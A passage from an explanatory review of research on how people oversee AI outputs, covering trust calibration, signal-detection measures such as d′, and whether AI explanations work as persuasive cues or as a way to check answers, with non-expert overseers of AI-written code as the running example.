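But the tool can ask only about choices it recognises. If the code was supposed to include every customer but skipped the last row by mistake, nothing would prompt a question, and the manager would still have to accept or reject the result. Chiou and her co-author plan to turn the five criteria into a scoring rubric and test it with participants. It is therefore too soon to tell whether more responsive systems lead to fewer wrong acceptances, and a tool that asks thoughtful questions could easily make people less careful about its answers.

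### How researchers measure calibration

Trust and capability are measured in different units, so it is hard to measure how well they match. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. Many used questionnaires, many recorded behaviour such as compliance, and often they did both. Many of the questionnaires distinguish between performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analysed these three separately.

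Researchers most often gave people systems of high and low reliability and tested whether they trusted the more reliable one more. A positive result shows that people can rank the systems, but they might still trust both far too much. Other studies correlated trust with reliability as it changed. This comes closer to measuring calibration, but the correlation can be high even if people overreact to every change or barely react at all.

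Eighteen of the studies compared people's reliance with an ideal amount. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate images to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability to work out how many images a person should delegate. They counted delegating more than that as overtrust and delegating fewer as undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people may delegate to save work, whatever they think of the aid.

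This last method measures trust by observing reliance, which is common. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI advice, notes recent evidence that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. A questionnaire showing that an overseer's trust is about right is therefore weak evidence about what they will approve.

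None of the three methods measures whether a person relies on the aid in the right cases. Two people could each delegate the ideal number of images to the aid, even if one chose the images it handles well and the other chose at random.

### Calibrated and catching nothing

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 scripts, of which 800 are correct, and an overseer believes that each has an 80% chance of being correct. The overseer is perfectly calibrated, but this belief doesn't help them tell correct scripts from faulty ones. If they accept every script that is more likely right than wrong, they accept all 1,000, including the 200 faulty ones. If they instead accept 80% at random to match the odds, they will, on average, accept 160 faulty scripts and reject 160 correct ones.

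In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback learned which assistant was reliable, as good calibration requires. Those with the accurate assistant then followed its first wrong answer, the fifth it gave, 67% of the time. Their trust matched the assistant's record, but they could not tell from that record that the fifth answer was wrong.

What the overseer lacks is discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from faulty ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, offers a way to measure it separately from the general readiness to accept. The measure is called d′ ("d-prime"):

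d′ = *z*(acceptance rate for correct outputs) − *z*(acceptance rate for faulty outputs)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. In the model behind the formula, each script gives the overseer some impression of how sound it is, and the overseer accepts those above a certain threshold. The impressions form two bell curves, one for correct scripts and one for faulty scripts, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. It is zero when both kinds of script look the same to the overseer, and moving the threshold alone does not change it.

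A second number, the criterion *c*, gives the position of the threshold. It is minus the average of the two *z* values, so a negative *c* means the overseer accepts readily and a positive *c* means the overseer rejects readily. Some studies treat faults as the thing to be detected, which reverses the sign of *c* but does not change d′.

In the next example, with invented figures, an overseer judges the same 1,000 scripts first without explanations and then with them.

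| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scripts accepted, out of 800 | 600 (75%) | 720 (90%) |
| Faulty scripts accepted, out of 200 | 100 (50%) | 146 (73%) |
| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 774 (77.4%) |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| *c* | −0.34 | −0.95 |

Without explanations, d′ is *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.50) = 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. With them, it is *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.73) = 1.28 − 0.61 = 0.67. The overseer is no better at telling good scripts from faulty ones and, as with the 100 scripts in the earlier example, has only become more willing to accept them. As a result, 46 more faulty scripts get through. Accuracy still rises by more than 7 percentage points, so anyone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped people judge the scripts.

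The explanations might still be worth having. They prevent 120 wrong rejections but cause 46 wrong acceptances, which is a net benefit unless a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection. However, the company could have made a similar trade-off without explanations by telling the overseer to accept code more readily. If accuracy were all that mattered, it could dismiss the overseer and accept everything, which would give 800 right decisions.

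If the explanations had improved discrimination, the overseer might have accepted the same 720 correct scripts but still only 100 faulty ones. Accuracy would then have been 82% and d′ would have risen to 1.28.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers of AI recommendations, also argues against relying on a single accuracy score and notes that improving discrimination and shifting the threshold require different designs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two designs can produce equal performance even if one has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

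### Using d′ on real decisions

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When their own answer differed from the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Putting those two averages through the formula gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. So people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they were reluctant to take advice that was usually better than their own judgement. The paper found no clear overall rise in d′ in the datasets that included explanations.

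The reluctance may not carry over to non-experts overseeing code, because they have no script of their own to prefer to the AI's. The poor discrimination is more likely to carry over, since a non-expert has less basis for judging code than a dermatologist has for judging a photograph of a mole.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to measure the loss from each problem separately. They compare what people achieve with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve from the same information. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's advice exactly as often as the people did, but who chooses the best cases in which to accept it. The loss that remains for this constrained decision-maker comes from relying too much or too little. The rest of the people's loss comes from relying in the wrong cases, which they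 call discrimination loss.

The overseer with explanations accepted 866 scripts and made 226 mistakes. If the display contained enough information to identify every fault, someone who had to accept 866 scripts could have accepted all 800 correct ones and only 66 faulty ones. Accepting too many scripts therefore accounts for 66 of the mistakes, and accepting the wrong ones accounts for the other 160, which are the discrimination loss. This measure is not interchangeable with d′, because it also depends on how many scripts the overseer accepts. Without explanations, the discrimination loss would be 200 mistakes, even though d′ is the same.

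Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Most of the loss in performance came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss. This gives designers a reason to put less effort into adjusting people's overall trust and more into helping them see which answers are likely to be wrong.

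Estimating d′ precisely takes a fair number of faulty outputs. If the overseer without explanations had judged 100 scripts instead of 1,000, with the same acceptance rates, the margin of error on the d′ of 0.67 would be about 0.6 either way. The usual formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide.

*z* has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so d′ can't be calculated for an overseer who accepts everything. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before working out the rates, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. With 800 correct scripts and 200 faulty ones, this gives a d′ of about 0.4 to someone who accepts all 1,000 without looking. The apparent skill comes entirely from the unequal totals, and it disappears if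 the test has as many faulty scripts as correct ones.

### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and argue that it is a poor standard. Nobody can apply it until the result is known, and consulting the best doctor in the world would count as inappropriate if the treatment happened to fail. Identical decisions can also receive opposite grades. If two loan applicants have identical details and the AI recommends both, but only one repays, a bank that followed the advice relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

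Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting the AI's recommendation is appropriate when the person should expect the AI to do better than they would. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI, and the AI turns out to be wrong, the decision is inappropriate under outcome grading but appropriate under strategy grading.

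Outcome grading also treats the accountant who missed the fault affecting 29 February as overreliant, while strategy grading accepts the approval. The colleague who approved a correct sales-tax script without reading it gets full marks under outcome grading, but perhaps not under strategy grading.

Whether a reliance strategy is judged appropriate depends on what the person based their expectation of performance on. Someone who knows only past performance can justify deferring to whichever party, human or AI, has the better record, but this can never beat that party working alone. To do better, the person has to decide case by case when to rely on the AI, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The AI's recommendation can also help them decide, for instance if the AI seldom gives false positives. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely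 helps further unless it lets the person verify the answer.

Good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with accuracies of 80% and 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise perfectly when it is. Both accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves. Their outcome-graded reliance is therefore nearly perfect, but Avery's final accuracy is only 82% and Blake's 55%, because they still make mistakes on the images they classify themselves. Likewise, a non-expert with perfect discrimination would reject every faulty script but still have no working replacement.

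Strategy grading has a particular problem with non-experts because it compares the AI with the person, and almost any tool will write better code than someone who can't code. Taken literally, this means that accepting every script from a mediocre tool would count as appropriate, even a script that calculates tax. As with misuse, the AI must be compared with the overseer's real alternatives, and the comparison must include the harm a fault could do.

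Outcomes are still useful when researchers collect enough of them. Researchers can learn little from one missed fault, because the accountant may just have been unlucky. But if the accountant accepted 73% of 200 faulty scripts and 73% of 200 correct ones, bad luck would be a poor explanation. Probably nothing they looked at helped them tell faulty scripts from correct ones.

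## Explanations as a reason to trust

An overseer who can't tell correct scripts from faulty ones may accept more of both when each comes with an explanation. The explanation could be working as a cue, a surface sign that people take as evidence of quality. A clear paragraph of reasons makes the tool seem competent, so the overseer accepts the script without checking it.

### How an explanation becomes a cue

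The argument has four premises:

1. The overseer can't judge the output directly.
2. The overseer can judge how the explanation reads, including whether it gives reasons, how long it is and how fluent it sounds.
3. People treat these features as signs that the output is right.
4. AI tools produce these features about equally well for correct and faulty outputs.

If all four are true, explanations will raise acceptance of correct and faulty outputs by similar amounts, lowering the threshold for acceptance without changing d′.

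The first two premises hold for non-expert overseers of code almost by definition. The argument therefore depends on whether people take fluency and detail as signs of correctness, and whether explanations for faulty outputs read as well as those for correct outputs.

Trusting a tool because of its explanations relies mostly on analogy and emotion, two of the routes to trust that Lee and See describe. The shop manager treats the tool like a colleague, and a colleague who can explain a calculation clearly has usually done it properly. This rule is sensible with people, because someone who is bluffing tends to struggle with the details, but a language model can easily produce plausible details for a wrong answer. Analysis would mean comparing the explanation with the script or with a figure worked out by hand, though the manager may feel analytical just because the explanation is about process.

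People appear to use an explanation's length as a cue to whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people, most of them without expertise in the subjects, who estimated from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers better when the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, so designers can make some wording informative.

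### Reasons, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study in which 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. Participants' final answers agreed with it in 33 of the cases where it was right and 9 of the cases where it was wrong. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

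Participants then tried the same questions again, with suggested follow-up prompts such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Checking sources seemed to help more. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. One of these participants found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board.

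The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they had published their analysis plan beforehand. In it, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got them right. Each question came with one prepared response from a fictional assistant called Theta. The response was right or wrong, had an explanation or not, and had links to sources or not. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once and never learned which answers were right.

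| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When shown only an answer, people agreed more often if it was wrong than if it was right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions whose true answers seem unlikely. When no sources were given, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points, multiplying the odds of agreeing by about 1.8. It raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The two effects were not reliably different.

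The participants' ratings support the premise that explanations read equally well whether the answer is right or wrong. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, people rated how well it justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong ones.

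Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit on wrong answers. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but some participants said that merely seeing links made an answer more credible, so a link to a useless page might have the same effect.

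People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One response from Theta, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, putting Brazil's share at about half. The contradictions arose by chance, and in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions could have contributed to the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

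The shop manager's explanation contains no contradiction to notice, only an omission.

This pattern predates chatbots that explain themselves. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people AI advice on law-school admission questions and on whether beer and book reviews were positive. Each condition had about 100 people. Explanations were not significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, however, it improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

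In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) similarly found that people who checked factual claims with the help of AI explanations or retrieved text were overconfident when they were wrong, while people without such help had low confidence throughout.

### Confirmation bias after reading the answer

A cue would do less harm if people corrected their first impression when they looked into the question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time.

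In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with an AI model for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's original answer. They moved towards that answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

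Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not make them more accurate overall, but in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read the AI's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, so the suggestions did not help. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, though that group is too small for a precise comparison.

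After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. The shop manager could make the same mistake by adding up the month's purchases, getting 160, and concluding that the script works. The total is right, but the script divides it by the wrong number of customers.

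Everyone in the two main groups saw both an answer and reasons for it, so this study can't show how much of the effect came from the reasons. It does suggest that telling overseers to "do their own research" helps little once they have read the AI's account.

### Averages over many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments on explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Across 7,706 participants, those who saw explanations were 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform one without them about 52.5% of the time.

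Even this may overstate the benefit of explanations. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the benefit was 0.05 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The benefit of having an AI's answer with an explanation, compared with having no AI, was 0.52 standard deviations, so most of it seems to come from the answer.

The explanations Haag covers mostly highlight the inputs that mattered, show similar cases, or show what would have changed the result, unlike the fluent paragraphs that chatbots write. The analysis also measures overall accuracy, so an average effect near zero could result from gains when the AI is right being offset by losses when it is wrong, as in the experiment on beer reviews.

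Feedback may matter more than the form of the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both explanations and the right answers, it did 0.30 better, though the interval around that estimate includes zero.

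None of these studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. But it would make sense if people needed feedback to learn which explanations to believe, and the shop manager gets very little.

### Does knowing the subject help?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 people, who said before seeing each answer whether they could solve the problem themselves. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly.

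| Could the person solve it? | Answer alone | With reasons for the answer | With reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it, given time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

One-sided reasons helped most when people knew something about the problem but not enough to solve it immediately. People who couldn't solve it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The groups were small and people rated their own knowledge, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible because people need some knowledge to notice that a reason is bad, and with enough knowledge they don't need the reasons at all.

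Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. Giving reasons for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. If explanations only persuaded people, the two increases should have been about equal. The increase was larger for correct answers in both this experiment and the one with Theta, which suggests that explanations also conveyed a little information. Neither experiment is precise enough to settle the question.

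Some explanations are very informative. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people law-school admission questions with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and correctly answered 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. With the AI's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and people's overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with the AI's 60%.

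This is the clearest result against the cue argument, though each condition had only 20 people. The result probably reflects the task, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. When Cohen and colleagues used abstract visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

The book reviews that Bansal and colleagues used may be a similar case, because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. People's ability to compare the explanation with something they understand seems to matter more than their general expertise.

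Enjoying effortful thinking may not protect people from overreliance either. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy such thinking but increased it among those who do.

### When the AI is usually right

If a coding tool is right 95% of the time, an explanation that makes people accept more of its work might seem to be doing them a favour. This objection is often correct. Suppose a share *p* of outputs is correct, and explanations raise acceptance of correct outputs by *a* percentage points and of faulty ones by *b* points. If a wrong acceptance is *k* times as bad as a wrong rejection, the explanations are worth having when

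*pa* > (1 − *p*)*bk*

In the experiment with Theta, *a* was 11 and *b* was 4.6. If those figures applied to a tool that is right half of the time, explanations would be worthwhile as long as a wrong acceptance was less than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The limit would be about 45 times for a tool that is right 95% of the time, and about 237 times for one that is right 99% of the time. Effects measured on trivia questions may not carry over to code, but it is still true for code that greater reliance is worthwhile more often when the tool is more accurate.

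The first study by Recchia and colleagues also gives the objection some support. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. But across the other 576 questions, participants rejected roughly 100 of the AI's right answers. Accepting every AI answer would have been better unless accepting a wrong answer was more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

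The objection fails when the overseer's job is to catch a rare and expensive fault. Suppose a company produces 1,000 payroll scripts, of which 10 are faulty. Without explanations, the overseer wrongly rejects 99 correct scripts and catches 4 faulty ones. With explanations, the overseer wrongly rejects 33 and catches 2. Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 895 to 959 but halve the number of faults caught.

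If each wrong rejection wastes half an hour, the explanations save 33 hours and let two more faults through. They are worth having only if the average payroll fault wastes less than 16.5 hours. An error that underpays 200 employees for three months would waste far more.

An explanation that works as a cue is a poor way to increase reliance, even where more reliance is justified, because it would also increase reliance on a bad tool. Theta was right only half of the time, yet its explanations still made people agree with it more. Showing staff the tool's track record, as Lee and See suggest, should increase reliance only if the tool is good.

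## Explanations as a means of checking

An explanation can also help by giving the overseer something to check. For example, the shop manager could have found the fault in a minute with a table of the four customers' spending, whether or not the tool seemed competent. Checking the answer this way takes far less skill than writing the program.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. They judge success by complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

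Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that the exit can be reached, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. They can then accept the good answers and solve only the mazes where the path fails. Together, the person and the AI can do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

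Fok and Weld compare the path to what computer scientists call a certificate, which makes an answer quick to confirm however long it took to find. Deciding whether the points of a large network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match can take a very long time. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

Certificates often work in only one direction. A valid path proves the exit can be reached, but an invalid one doesn't prove it can't. Testing code usually works the other way round, since one wrong result on a sample proves a script is faulty, but a right result doesn't prove it is correct.

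It is also harder to certify that something is the best, or that it always works. Suppose a maze has three exits and we want to know which is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show this. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they did not test it. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path was the shortest, unless the maze had only one route to each exit. The same problem arises with a script that must be right for every possible customer.

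Most explanations don't work like certificates. An AI that judges film reviews might highlight the words that influenced it most, but these can look sensible when the verdict is wrong, or silly when it is right, which tempts people to reject a correct answer. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether people can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning. The table of customers' spending doesn't show how the tool wrote the script, but it would have exposed the fault.

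Checking an answer still takes some knowledge, even if only of what counts as a valid path through a maze. Fok and Weld cite research on groups solving puzzles, which found that a group could succeed if one member had the right answer and the others could recognise it. A shop manager who doesn't program can tell whether an average is correct, but not whether a line of code is.

### A tally of 29 results

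Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together outperformed both.

| | Complementary performance | No complementary performance | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the three unclear cases, people and AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

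This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Also, 17 of the 21 failures involved explanations that show how much each input influenced the AI, often on tasks where nobody can confirm the answer at the time, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The tally therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task.

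Some of the classifications are also debatable. Fok and Weld classified the law-school questions used by Bansal and colleagues as ones where explanations did not allow verification. Yet Cohen and colleagues later found that explanations of such questions raised people's accuracy well above the AI's. The theory may still hold, because a better explanation of the same kind of question may be easier to check. But researchers need to measure how easy checking is before they see the results. Otherwise they can call any explanation that worked verifiable, which makes the theory impossible to disprove.

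### Passages to check and reasons to believe

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) tested this more directly by asking 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

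The acceptance rates and d′ in the table follow from the overall acceptance and accuracy that Irons and colleagues report, so they are approximate.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Seconds per judgement | Confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | 46 | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | 33 | 4.2 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | 25 | 4.2 |

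People given explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people given paragraphs, and felt just as sure of their judgements. Most of the increase came from a greater readiness to accept answers, since the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly differed between the groups. People given paragraphs judged answers nearly as well as people given the full article, and took less time.

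The experiment had no group without supporting material, so it can't show how much each kind added. Despite its instructions, the language model also sometimes generated explanations that identified a wrong answer as wrong, and the researchers kept them. A tool whose explanations always supported its answers might have misled people more.

Paragraphs also had a weakness when an answer was a list or a summary, because the facts needed to check it could be spread across the whole article. People who saw only three paragraphs tended to reject such answers.

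Explanations are more useful to people who need them and can follow them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge an AI's answers to competition maths problems. The students evidently didn't need the AI's working, since they were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. When AI models had to judge the answers immediately, seeing the working raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

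Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to produce working that made their remaining errors harder to spot. For one model, they looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the AI judges had accepted without seeing any working. When shown the working, the judges rejected 72% of such answers from the model before it was trained on people's preferences between answers, but only 60% afterwards. Rewording the explanations did not help, but adding outside information did, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem. If this carries over to code, a coding tool could become more reliable while its explanations become less useful for catching the remaining faults.

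People can also have a good means of checking and use it badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting information from a chatbot, but many still relied on the chatbot too much. They started from its answer and looked for confirmation. When the chatbot was wrong, they agreed with it more often if its tone was warm.

### Five maze experiments

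If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, easier checks should reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, this path always went through a wall.

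Overreliance here is the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. The five studies involved 731 different people, some of whom are counted in more than one.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
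| 2 | 340 | Whether the path was highlighted or written out in words | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path on medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Overreliance fell to 0% when the path changed colour after going through a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to see the path | People gave up more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than a written one |

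The easy mazes were 10 squares wide and the hard ones 50. Tracing the AI's path saved people a lot of time on a hard maze but little on an easy one, where they could find the exit about as quickly themselves. When the path was written as a long list of moves, such as "left, up, right, up", it was so tedious to follow that people relied on the AI about as much as if they had seen no path. This is also evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

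Because overreliance shrank when a path became easier to read or a bonus rose by 49 cents, Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that it is at least partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Earlier experiments had led some researchers to treat overreliance as an unavoidable bias that explanations leave unchanged or make worse.

Some findings fit less well. The researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would also help on medium mazes, but it didn't. Before the maze studies, they had tried a similar experiment in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted in the text. They stopped it early because the effects looked small. Many participants had skimmed the passages, so the highlights may have saved them little effort. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it afterwards.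 The 0% result also comes from only 15 people.

Effort also does not explain all overreliance. Skitka's students could have checked the aid by glancing at a gauge, and bonuses did not eliminate the overconfidence that Recchia and colleagues found.

The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because everyone knows what a wall is and every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The shop manager's explanation contained nothing as easy to check.

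### People and an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an influential early experiment, seemed to show that people could get good answers from an unreliable AI just by talking to it. It studied scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable at a task than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and researchers then compare their answers with the experts' to see how well they did.

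Some participants answered specialised exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too long to read in that time. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the model's best score alone was 66%. On the story questions, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, while the model's best score alone was 67%.

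Participants' strategies on the stories fit the verification theory well. They asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for that quotation. On the exam questions they had no text to search, so they asked about individual facts, or restarted the conversation and asked again to see whether the answer changed.

The experiment was very small, with five participants per task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for scoring too well on their own. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which let participants learn which strategies worked, but people who oversee code seldom get that feedback.

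Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They suggest that much of the gain came from a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the assistant when you don't.

A rough calculation shows what score that strategy could produce. If people knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, they would score 57%, as they did on their own. If they kept the answers they knew and took the assistant's for the rest, and it was right on 57% of those (its score when asked directly), they would score about 76%. That is almost exactly what they achieved with its help, and it wouldn't require them to judge any of the assistant's arguments. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so checking quotations may have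 added something there. Both estimates assume that the assistant does equally well on the questions people know and those they don't, which may be too generous.

A non-expert overseer can't use this strategy on code, because they don't already know any of the programming. When Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants knew little about, people with the assistant did worse than the AI alone. Questioning the assistant still helped sometimes. In 40 of the 72 cases where someone answered correctly although the AI had originally been wrong, they had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from its replies.

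More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used sandwiching in software to study users who can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably check the result.

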